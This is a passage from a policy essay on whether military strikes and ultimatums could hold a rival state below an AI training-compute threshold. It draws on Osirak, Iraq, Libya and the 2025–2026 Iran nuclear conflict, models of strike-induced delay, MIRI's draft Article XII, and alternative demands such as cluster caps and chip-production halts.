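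Within a week the two sides disagreed about what they had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026) reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi said supervising the dilution obviously required inspections, possibly within days, while Gharibabadi said only a final agreement could settle the matter. The memorandum then broke down over a separate issue, control of the Strait of Hormuz, and by July American forces were announcing new strikes.

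From August the United States relied mainly on what Scribner (2026) calls an open-ended economic squeeze (*Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes*). In October Trump said he would not attack before the congressional elections in November, which were only weeks away. In November he said he wanted a deal with no end date, which would bind Iran even under a less competent American president, and that he was not interested in regime change for now (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп має намір укласти з Іраном безстрокову угоду*). Iran's concern is that the United States might not keep to a deal, since an American president abandoned the last one. At the start of December the blockade continued and the talks were deadlocked, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

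### Whether strikes delay a program or strengthen resolve

Scholars have argued for decades about what bombing does to a nuclear program, mostly by discussing a single raid. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of the raid point out that it denied Iraq a possible source of plutonium and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the commander of the Israeli air force for making the American task easier.

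*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on interviews with senior Iraqi scientists and officials, finds that Iraq had no organised weapons program before the raid on Osirak and started a secret one because of it. By its account, the raid made the government more determined to build a weapon but forced it to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor. The new program was badly run, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq close to being able to build a weapon.

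A simple calculation shows how both effects combine. Suppose a program needs W more years of work at its current pace, a strike destroys L years of work, and the government then multiplies its effort by r. The remaining time changes from W to

(W + L) / r.

The strike delays the program only if r, the factor by which effort rises afterward, is less than 1 + L / W, where L is the years of work destroyed and W is the years that remained before the strike. With W = 10 and L = 5, a 20% increase in effort leaves 12.5 years to go, a delay of two and a half years. If the government doubles its effort, only 7.5 years remain, and the program finishes two and a half years sooner than it would have without the strike. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests why early strikes are risky. When most of the work remains, there is little to destroy, and a modest rise in effort can cancel the damage.

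The Osirak debate is hard to settle because nobody knows what Iraq would have done without the raid. Saddam might have started a weapons program anyway, and the 1991 war ended the one he had. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, though civil war broke out there four years later.

The evidence from Iran is incomplete. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. This supports the argument that bombing delayed the program, although the agency could not enter the sites. Iran's foreign minister says the country's official nuclear doctrine has not changed. But Iran has refused to give up enrichment or hand over its uranium after two rounds of bombing. The United States went back to war within nine months of announcing that the program no longer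 existed.

### What carries over to compute limits

The table scores the demands on the five conditions for a bounded war aim. The scores are judgments, and people who think the 2015 agreement was too weak would score it lower on sufficiency.

| Case | Definite | Sufficient | Durable | Verifiable | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Mostly | Not for the United States | Yes | Partly | No |
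| Libya, 2003 | Yes | For the weapons dispute | Yes | Mostly | Until 2011 |
| Iran, 2015 agreement | Yes | Disputed | For 10 to 15 years | Yes, at declared sites | No, ended in 2018 |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | No | Unclear | No | Not since June 2025 | No |

In these cases, diplomats wrote usable limits for missiles and uranium, and inspectors could check many of them. Pressure continued or returned mainly because the coercer also wanted something else, such as a different government, or because a new leader or dispute changed what it wanted. An agreed method for counting FLOP would not stop a coercer from continuing or renewing pressure over a compute threshold for the same reasons.

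Training compute is also harder to verify than uranium enrichment. An inspector can sample uranium, and any competent laboratory will measure the same enrichment percentage now or in ten years. A training run leaves no such sample. An inspector can count a model's parameters from the finished weights, but cannot tell from them how many tokens the developer used to train it or how much computation went into an earlier teacher model.

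Better centrifuges shorten the time needed to enrich uranium from 3.67% to weapons grade, which is why the 2015 agreement restricted research on them, much as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms. But better algorithms also allow more capable models to be trained within a fixed compute limit, while better centrifuges don't make uranium at 3.67% more dangerous. The demand on Iran changed for political reasons alone. A compute threshold could change both for political reasons and because of algorithmic progress, and the target would struggle to tell whether the coercer was correcting for better algorithms or asking for more.

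Libya could largely prove its good faith by letting foreigners fly its equipment out of the country. A target of coercion over AI could ship out its chips in the same way, but handing over its model weights would not offer the same proof, because it could keep copies.

Iraq's experience suggests how a target might comply and still fail to convince anyone. A state with a secret cluster might respond to an ultimatum by shutting it down, wiping the machines and selling the chips. That would stop the forbidden training but also destroy the evidence of how much the state had done. It would do better to keep the logs and hardware for inspectors, but only if admitting to the cluster didn't bring on an attack. A coercer could encourage this by promising not to punish anything the target disclosed within a set period. Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to make its declaration and no protection if it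 told the truth later.

These cases can't show how often technical demands succeed, because all three countries eventually came under attack, so the sample excludes any country that complied and was never attacked. The three were also far weaker than the United States, and none had nuclear weapons. A state that made a similar demand of the United States or China would risk retaliation against its cities.

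## Whether force can reach the end state and whether the target would believe it

A coercer could hold a rival below a compute threshold by destroying the machines that large training runs need, or by inflicting enough harm that the rival gives up large runs itself. If bombing alone could keep every run under the limit, it would hardly matter whether the target believed that compliance would end the attacks.

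### How much delay strikes can buy

A quantitative model from July 2026 estimates how far attacks on computing hardware would set back the United States or China on the way to superintelligence. It works in four steps:

1. Choose an amount of effective compute that stands for a dangerous AI system.
2. Forecast how much computing power each country will have and how concentrated it will be.
3. Forecast how fast algorithms will improve, which depends partly on compute because researchers need it for experiments.
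4. Remove some of the hardware and see how much later the country reaches the chosen amount.

The mildest scenarios are single attacks on either the largest data centers or chip production. A middle scenario combines the two. In the most severe, the attacker destroys 90% of a country's compute and then 90% of whatever the country adds each month. The estimated delay is roughly one to five years overall. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produces a delay of more than three years.

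Strikes on data centers alone achieve little because countries add new hardware quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year, so it will add 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second. If an attack destroys 90 units but construction continues as planned, the country has 110 units after one year instead of 200, which puts it about ten months behind schedule. After two years it has 310 instead of 400 and is only four or five months behind.

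The target can also pool its surviving compute. If its government gives nine-tenths of that compute to the leading project, all for AI research, this nearly cancels the effect of the middle scenario. For example, suppose the leading laboratory has 25 of a country's 100 units and an attack destroys 70. Nine-tenths of the remaining 30 is 27, which is more than the laboratory had before. Other companies and their customers would bear the loss. In the strike model, the leading project gains in the same way after the milder attacks on chip production.

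These are one person's estimates, built on forecasts of chip production and algorithmic progress that other analysts dispute. They assume that the target keeps racing no matter what, with its government paying for new data centers if investors and insurers withdraw. A less determined target would be delayed longer. The strike model also treats each algorithmic improvement as equally useful at every scale, although Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important one helped more in larger runs. And it covers only the destruction of hardware, not cyberattacks or sanctions.

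Strikes delay a program most when they come early, but at that stage there is little evidence that the program is dangerous enough to justify them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a simulation, arguing that sabotage could slow the most advanced projects for a while but is unlikely to halt progress permanently. Developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without large data centers as algorithms and chips improve and they learn to spread training over many places.

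### What the surviving chips could do

The strike model measures delay to superintelligence. Enforcing a training threshold by destruction would be much harder than causing such a delay, because most proposed thresholds are below the compute developers already use for training. Suppose the target has a million H100-equivalents and an attack destroys 90% of them. The remaining 100,000 could still pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. If the attack destroyed 99.9%, the last 1,000 chips could do it in a month.

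Strikes alone therefore can't keep a rival below the threshold. The target has to choose to stay under it, or the coercer has to keep attacking as long as the target keeps rebuilding. A permanent campaign against a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous and might not be possible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The strike-model study counts several dozen sites rather than hundreds, but still considers a Chinese first strike on the United States almost infeasible.

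### Why a target would give way

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND had earlier raised a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might fail, because a state that halts its AI development loses the program, which is about what it would lose through sabotage.

In the earlier condition for compliance, (p − q) × C > V, this would make the harm from the punishment, C, equal to the value of what the target gives up, V. The target would then gain nothing by complying, even if defiance made an attack certain (p = 1) and compliance ruled one out (q = 0).

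This objection only partly applies to a compute threshold, because a threshold doesn't require the target to give up its whole program. The target would keep its chips, existing models and smaller training runs, so V would be lower. C would be higher than the loss of the program alone, because an attack would also destroy expensive buildings and could lead to a wider war.

The delay estimates, however, strengthen the objection. An attack sets the target back a few years, while the restrictions could last much longer. Suppose that each year of unrestricted AI development is worth 10 to the target, and that a threshold would take away 6 of that. In an attack, the target would lose three years of development (30) and suffer 20 in other damage, so C is 50. With p at 80% and q at 10%, (p − q) × C is 35. The target would lose 60 under a ten-year limit, which is more than 35, so it defies the coercer.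 It would lose only 18 under a three-year limit, so it complies. The figures are invented, but a threat to delay a program probably can't support a demand to restrict it for much longer than the delay.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND objection and reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the program. They imagine a rival that pursues superintelligence whatever the consequences. If other states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, especially fully autonomous AI research, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting its facilities costs money it could have spent on research. If it keeps going despite repeated warnings, other states have better evidence of its intentions and a stronger case for harsher action. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences once it expected such a response.

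This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow and redirect a rival, but it undercuts much of the case for a declared end state. A coercer content to slow the target down can carry on indefinitely without getting what it demanded. Redirecting the target may not help much either, because a laboratory that can't safely do large runs has more reason to look for methods that work in small ones, and those methods weaken the threshold as a limit on capability.

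Protecting a facility also reveals little about a state's intentions. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it in a surprise attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours greater resilience, as part of a strategy that doesn't try to restrict the pace of AI development. A rival that followed this defensive advice would look just like the belligerent state that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

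Resilience is one of several alternatives to compliance. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI program: protecting its facilities so that an attack would fail, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals, for example by sharing technology or opening its work to them. A target might try all three before it accepted a limit. It could also speed up its program. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent it, so a late ultimatum might persuade the target to finish as fast as possible.

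Delaney nevertheless thinks the United States would probably back down after an effective Chinese attack. That is plausible if the alternative is a world war, but less plausible if the United States expects the attacks to continue after it backs down.

### A written end state for strikes

Very few documents set out how attacks on an AI program would end. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty describes a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. *Article XII*, on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, sets out this right in detail. No state has adopted it. In the notes to the website's full text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

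Under Article XII, a member state may attack when it has credible evidence that another state is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. The other state need not have joined the treaty. The attacker must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could cover nearly every case, because a state that fears a sudden breakthrough will think it has no time for sanctions.

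The attacker must publish a statement that explains the attack's protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, and commits the attacker to stop once the target meets stated conditions. A coercer could adopt this requirement without any treaty. The target would then know what to do, and other governments could see whether the coercer later changed its terms. But the requirement doesn't restrict which conditions the attacker sets. One attacker might demand an end to training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and another might demand the surrender of every large cluster.

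The statement also matters because much of the sabotage envisioned under MAIM is covert. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so a target that had suffered secret sabotage couldn't tell whether a new failure was an accident or a broken promise. An attacker that admits its operations can at least say when they have stopped. But Article XII lets the attacker delay the statement until "security permits", so a covert campaign could go unannounced for months.

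A state may attack under Article XII only to prevent the development or deployment of superintelligence. It may not use the attack as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or broader military objectives. This rule addresses much of what went wrong with the demands on Iraq and Iran. The American demand for Iran's "unconditional surrender" would have clearly violated it. But the rule covers only attacks under Article XII, so it wouldn't have protected Gaddafi, because NATO attacked Libya over a different dispute.

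**The conditions for stopping.** The attacks must end without delay when any one of three things happens:

1. The treaty's international agency certifies that the forbidden activities have ceased.
2. Someone verifies that the target has surrendered its large clusters or other key assets, or that they have been destroyed.
3. The attacker itself determines that the threat has abated, and tells the agency.

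The third condition depends on the attacker's judgment, but as written, any one of the conditions is enough to end the attacks. The attacker's judgment can therefore end them early but can't prolong them after the agency has certified compliance. This could be useful to a coercer that wants to stop before it has full proof. By itself, the condition doesn't protect the target, since the target can't make the attacker reach that judgment.

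Certification is therefore the condition that matters most to the target, but the article contains two different tests for it. One requires only that particular activities end. The other, in an earlier paragraph, has the attacks cease when the agency verifies that "the threat no longer exists". This second test is much stricter, because a state that has stopped all its large runs still has its researchers, chips and existing models, and an attacker could call any of them a threat. The drafters would have to choose one of the two tests before anyone could use the article as an end state.

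Besides training runs, the forbidden activities include breaches of the treaty's rules on chips and research. If the attack was a response to forbidden research, the agency would have to certify that the research had ended, which is far harder than confirming that a cluster is switched off. Surrender is easier to confirm, but the target loses much more. The treaty defines a large cluster as anything above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, so a state that surrendered would keep hardly any useful concentration of AI chips.

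Certification would also do little to stop an attacker from starting again. The next day, the attacker could claim to have credible evidence that the target was about to resume, and begin a new operation with a new statement.

The treaty's members must not retaliate against a "measured" attack that meets the article's requirements. The Executive Council later reviews each attack, and if it finds one unnecessary or disproportionate, it can call for sanctions or require the attacker to give up AI hardware. The website's version of the Council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority, so no single state could block a ruling the way the United States could block the lifting of sanctions on Iraq. But a target would have to hold back its forces while waiting for the review. A target outside the treaty would have no such duty, and a nuclear-armed one would be unlikely to accept it.

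The drafters hope that quick procedures will resolve most disputes before anyone attacks. A state that raises a concern should get an explanation within five days, and inspectors should be able to enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the agency calling for an inspection. These deadlines are very short by diplomatic standards, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in five days, 17 times the treaty's limit. The drafters concede that no treaty can prevent a state from taking actions it considers necessary for its security.

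Article XII is strongest inside an agreement that binds all its members to the same limits. Outside such an agreement, the coercer would have to find another body to certify compliance, and no court or council would review its actions. The coercer could still publish its terms, renounce broader aims and promise to accept an outsider's certificate, but the target would have to decide how much to trust those promises.

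### How the demand could look like a bid for dominance

A target has good reason to suspect that a coercer wants more than a limit. If the target stays at 10^24 FLOP while the coercer keeps training larger models, the gap between their effective compute widens by a factor of 25 in two years at the growth rates used earlier. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A leading state that gave in to a close rival's threat could therefore lose its lead to that rival within a year.

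The argument for sabotage gives the target another reason to distrust the coercer. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that no state can trust a rival with superintelligence. If so, a target that complies would give up its own chance to build superintelligence first, without being able to trust the coercer with it. A coercer that attacks because superintelligence would decide the balance of power can't easily persuade the target that it will be safe without superintelligence.

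The target might be less afraid if it doubted that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defense against one. If he is right, a nuclear-armed target could accept a limit without risking its survival, but the coercer would also have less reason to attack. Mueller adds that governments act on what they believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. The danger may be greatest when both sides believe superintelligence is decisive, because the coercer then has the strongest reason to attack and the target has the strongest reason to refuse.

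If the coercer is the United States, China could also point to evidence of American aims that predates any ultimatum. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the American export controls of October 2022 as part of a policy that combined support for American AI companies with slowing China's progress. Anthropic, a leading American developer, argues in an essay about AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic doesn't speak for the American government, and wanting to stay ahead is different from wanting to dominate. But a suspicious official in Beijing might not see much difference if an American ultimatum limited only Chinese training runs.

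Other features of the demand could also suggest that the coercer wants to keep its rival weak. The coercer may say that the threshold has to fall because algorithms have improved, but a coercer with that aim would say the same. The inspections it needs to check compliance would also give it a map of the target's computing capacity. If it kept its export controls after the target had accepted the limit, the target could reasonably ask what they were still for.

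The target has another reason for doubt because strikes are estimated to delay its program by only a few years. A coercer that knows this must have some plan for those years, which might be to negotiate a lasting agreement or to build superintelligence itself. The strike model's author expects the attacker either to keep racing or to impose monitoring under threat of force, which the target would be under intense pressure to evade. Unless the coercer explains how it will use the delay, the target has to plan for the worst case.

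### What would count against that reading

A promise is weak evidence of limited aims, because a coercer would make the same promise whether its aims were limited or not. Suppose the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the coercer wants dominance. If 90% of dominance-seeking coercers and 95% of limited ones would announce limited aims, the announcement lowers the target's estimate only to about 49%. Stopping attacks as soon as an outside body certifies compliance, even though the coercer's own intelligence agencies have doubts, would be stronger evidence. If 80% of limited coercers but only 20% of dominance-seeking ones would do this, it would lower the original 50% estimate to 20%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the target should look for acts that would hinder a state seeking dominance.

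A coercer could provide such evidence in several ways. During the attacks, it could spare data centers that mostly serve customers, even if destroying them would weaken the target further. It could keep its original compute threshold even when the target was too weak to resist a lower one. After certification, it could lift the export controls it had justified by the danger of large training runs. Its treatment of earlier targets would also matter, as a record of keeping bargains did in the experiment by Cebul and colleagues. Accepting the same limit itself, or sharing the benefits of AI, would probably be more persuasive.

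Formal pledges might help a little. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, but he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

Most of the stronger evidence would appear only after the target had begun to comply. A compute threshold has an advantage here over many other demands, because compliance is easy to reverse. Czechoslovakia couldn't recover its border fortifications after giving up the Sudetenland, but a state that pauses its large training runs still has its chips and could restart within days if the attacks continued. The target could therefore test the coercer's promise with a short pause. At the same growth rates, a three-month pause would increase the coercer's advantage in effective compute by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 25 for a two-year pause.

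A target that can restart training within days has made only a small concession, so the coercer may want something harder to undo, such as the surrender of chips, before it ends its campaign. Each such step would make the coercer safer but leave the target with less to fall back on if the coercer's promise turned out to be false.

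## Other end states a coercer could declare

A coercer could demand limits on chips or buildings, on what a laboratory does with its models, or on how long a restriction lasts, instead of a limit on the total compute of a training run. Most of these options come from proposals for peacetime agreements that would bind both sides, so using one as an ultimatum goes beyond what its drafters intended.

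The table shows how eight demands score on the five conditions. The scores are judgments made for the case of a target that already has large clusters and capable models.

| Demand | Definite | Sufficient | Durable | Verifiable | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^25 FLOP | With an agreed counting rule | Doubtful | No | Only with inspectors | Doubtful |
| No cluster faster than 10^19 FLOP/s | Mostly | Doubtful | No | Mostly, even from outside | Doubtful |
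| No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites | Yes | Only with rules on use | No | Only with inspectors | Doubtful |
| Named data centers switched off | Yes | Until others replace them | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| No new AI chips made or imported | Mostly | Not while old chips work | Partly | Mostly | Doubtful |
| No fully autonomous AI research | No | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
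| Large runs declared in advance, with no cap | Mostly | Only against surprise | Partly | Only with inspectors | Somewhat likelier |
| No run above 10^25 FLOP until a fixed date | With an agreed counting rule | For a time | If the term is short | Only with inspectors | Somewhat likelier |

### Limits on speed and on chips

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap processing speed as well as total compute. *A Narrow Path* sets the speed cap at 10^19 FLOP/s, the rated speed of about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s.

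The higher figure applies to the rate at which a model computes its outputs, so it restricts inference, which a training threshold does not. The limit is generous, since a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and could produce 500 million tokens a second before reaching it. To enforce the limit, an inspector would have to know which chips were running which model, and the two sides would have to agree on whether thousands of copies working together count as one model.

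A cap on the size of each cluster is easier to check than a cap on training compute. If the coercer demands that no group of linked chips have a rated speed above 10^19 FLOP/s, inspectors only have to count chips, and disputes over synthetic data and teacher models don't arise. The limit is also close to the size at which satellites can find a site that nobody has hidden. But it restricts training only loosely. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the limit performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and a target with a million H100s could keep a hundred such clusters.

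The coercer would also have to define a cluster. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a job together. If the coercer used the location test, the owner of a data center with 100,000 H100s would have to move or scrap nine-tenths of them, even if the chips only served customers. If the coercer looked only at the links, the owner could comply by disconnecting cables and later reconnect them.

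Scher and colleagues use this definition for a much stricter rule, under which any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. They chose the number to fit their training limits. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts to require approval, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The chip limit alone doesn't forbid any training, so a target could move all its chips into declared facilities and keep training there unless the coercer also restricted their use.

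The draft gives states 120 days to gather their chips and submit a register, which they must then update at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues also consider doing this in stages, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the next 30. Stages would suit a coercer because it could suspend its attacks after each one, giving the target some evidence that complying stops the attacks. But they would also give the target more time to hide its smaller clusters, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

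The draft counts broken or surplus chips as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction. This rule addresses a problem Iraq created for itself in 1991, when it destroyed weapons in secret and could not prove it afterwards. A coercer that stated the rule at the start would give the target a reason to keep its old hardware until inspectors could watch it being destroyed.

### Closing sites and stopping the supply of chips

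The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships each power had to scrap. A coercer could similarly list data centers and demand that the target switch them off. Both sides would know which buildings the demand covered. A site with 100,000 H100s gives off about 100 MW of heat, so thermal images from satellites should show whether it is still running.

To make sure nobody carried the chips elsewhere, the two sides could borrow a method from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at designated former missile factories. Inspectors watched the perimeter and could weigh large vehicles leaving the plant and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the plant. A similar arrangement at a data center would reveal little about the target's models or methods.

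A list of sites to close is weak because the target can train somewhere else or build a new data center. The coercer then has to add another site, and each addition would be a new demand on a target that had met the last one. Closing a site also cuts off its ordinary customers, who may have had nothing to do with the training run.

A coercer could also demand that the target neither make nor import AI chips, which would turn the early red line that Abecassis suggests in MIRI's critique of MAIM into an end state. Abecassis accepts that a line this early would delay some of AI's other benefits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a halt to production would be feasible because so few factories can make frontier chips. These factories may also make smartphone chips, but Scher and colleagues say that AI chips are easy to tell apart, for example by their large high-bandwidth memory.

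A halt to chip production leaves the target with the chips it already has. Suppose it has one million chips and 25% of them wear out each year (an invented rate). After four years it would have about 316,000. But if better algorithms triple the value of each operation every year, the effective compute of the remaining chips grows 2.25-fold a year (0.75 × 3), or about 26-fold over the four years. The halt would slow the target considerably, because it could otherwise add chips too, but the danger to the coercer would continue to grow.

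Scher and colleagues estimate that if states also decommissioned their existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence. That would give a coercer far more warning than any limit on training. But the target would lose nearly every use of advanced AI, and Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips running under supervision.

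The location of chip factories makes a production halt harder to present as a limited aim. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan. If China demanded that production there stop, the United States could not comply by itself, and few governments would believe the demand was unrelated to China's claim to the island. Pauly found this kind of entanglement in the pressure on South Africa. If the United States were the coercer, it could block many chip exports to China without Chinese consent, but stopping production in Chinese factories would require China's agreement or further attacks.

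### Demands about what the models do

A ban on fully autonomous AI research would prohibit the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja fear most. It would not need tightening as algorithms improved, because it would apply however much compute the research used. The target could keep its chips, its customers and even its large training runs. In theory, the ban would give the coercer the most safety for the smallest sacrifice by the target.

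Nobody outside the laboratory could tell whether the target was complying with a limit on how it used existing models. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that a state isn't creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. The monitoring that some companies apply to their customers wouldn't help, because a government could run the model on its own machines.

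A coercer might instead demand the removal of existing models. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafts a ban on developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Banning possession and use would cover the older models that a limit on new training runs leaves in place. But a coercer that suspected a hidden copy could always deny that the target had met the demand.

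These demands differ mainly because AI chips have so many uses. Anything the coercer can count or photograph, such as a chip or a building, also serves hospitals, banks and software companies, so a physical demand stops much more than the activity the coercer fears. In the earlier condition for compliance, (p − q) × C > V, this raises V, the value of what the target gives up. A demand about capability keeps V low, but the coercer may miss real violations, which lowers p, and may punish imagined ones, which raises q. A compute threshold falls between the two. It spares more civilian activity than closing data centers does, and it is easier to check than a ban on autonomous research, though a low limit still can't be checked from outside.

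### Declaring runs without limiting them

The mildest demand would let the target train as much as it liked if it announced large runs first. Daley's August 2026 article describes a peacetime version, in which the United States and China would each have to declare in advance any run above a set amount of compute on covered chips and let monitors follow it. The article does not specify the amount. *Keep the Future Human* would require reports on models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, in addition to its caps.

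Arguments about how to count compute would matter less if the coercer demanded declarations instead of a ban. A laboratory unsure whether its project had passed 10^25 FLOP could declare it, whereas under a ban it would have to cancel it. Lowering the threshold later would also burden the target relatively little. How much the target gives up depends, though, on what a declaration must contain. Scher and colleagues' treaty, which has both reporting and a ban, requires all the training code and supervised access to all the data. Daley would give a joint secretariat only narrowly specified records of chip use, with further access if the evidence suggested a breach.

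Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap. He expects it to appeal to both sides only if both accept that AI development will continue and neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. A state that fears such a monopoly may welcome warning when it is behind, but has little reason to give it when it is ahead. A coercer that has started bombing data centers probably has this fear, and learning the date of the next large run would not remove it, but might help the coercer time its next strike. Daley's suggested responses to violations, such as closer inspection or suspended market access, suit two sides that are no longer attacking each other.

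### Limits that expire

A coercer can say when any of these demands would end. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which is a long time for a state to accept restrictions imposed by a rival. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough. They would keep the restrictions until conditions improve, for example until researchers have had years of success in making AI systems act as intended. Under Miotti's treaty, an agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build advanced AI safely.

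Such conditions make sense in a treaty about safety, since nobody knows how long the research will take. They are much less attractive to a target of coercion, because someone, possibly the coercer, has to decide when they have been met. A calendar date removes that decision, but the coercer has to accept that the limit will end even if the danger has not.

### One run or every run

Suppose a coercer learns that its rival is about to start a 90-day training run on 100,000 H100s at a single site. At 40% utilisation, the run would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The coercer fears the resulting model could automate AI research. It can demand "stop this run at this site for twelve months" or "never exceed 10^25 FLOP".

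The site demand is definite if the coercer explains what stopping means. If the site may go on serving customers, someone has to check that it isn't also training. If it must be switched off, satellites can probably confirm it, but the customers lose their service. The permanent threshold needs an agreed rule for counting compute, and inspectors.

Algorithmic progress also weakens the site demand less than it weakens a fixed threshold. Without interference, the run would finish after three months. If the target waits a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, it needs only 30 days at the same site and finishes after 13 months, ten months late. If algorithms become 60 times as efficient, it needs a day and a half and is still nine months late. The coercer can therefore roughly predict the delay without knowing the rate of progress, while a fixed threshold might last for years or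 only a few months.

This works only if the target has nowhere else to do the run. A second site of the same size could take over the run with little delay. A site a tenth as large would need about 900 days with the same methods. The coercer could extend its demand to cover the same run at any location, but it would then need to know what the target's other clusters were doing.

The narrower demand is also easier to accept because it requires less trust in the coercer's promise to stop. In an earlier example, the target lost 50 from an attack and 6 from each year of a compute limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target would also lose 6 by closing this site for a year, and that it expects an attack with 80% probability if it defies the coercer. It should then comply even if it sees a 65% chance of being attacked anyway, since complying reduces its expected loss from an attack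 by (0.80 − 0.65) × 50 = 7.5, which is more than 6. Under a ten-year threshold, it would lose 60 by complying, so it would defy the coercer even if it fully trusted the promise to stop, because its expected loss from an attack is only 0.80 × 50 = 40.

Like any temporary limit, the site demand is insufficient because the target can start a larger training run when the year ends. If the coercer then issues a second demand, and later a third, the target will learn that each concession leads to another demand, and together the demands will start to resemble a permanent limit that the coercer never admitted to wanting.

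The coercer could reduce this risk by saying at the start what will happen after twelve months. It might promise to end the halt then regardless of other events, and propose that both states use the year to negotiate a system for declaring large runs. The June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran similarly put a freeze first and left the permanent limit for later, and it collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz. An unrelated dispute could end these talks too, but the target would still have met the original demand in full on a date that both sides knew in advance.
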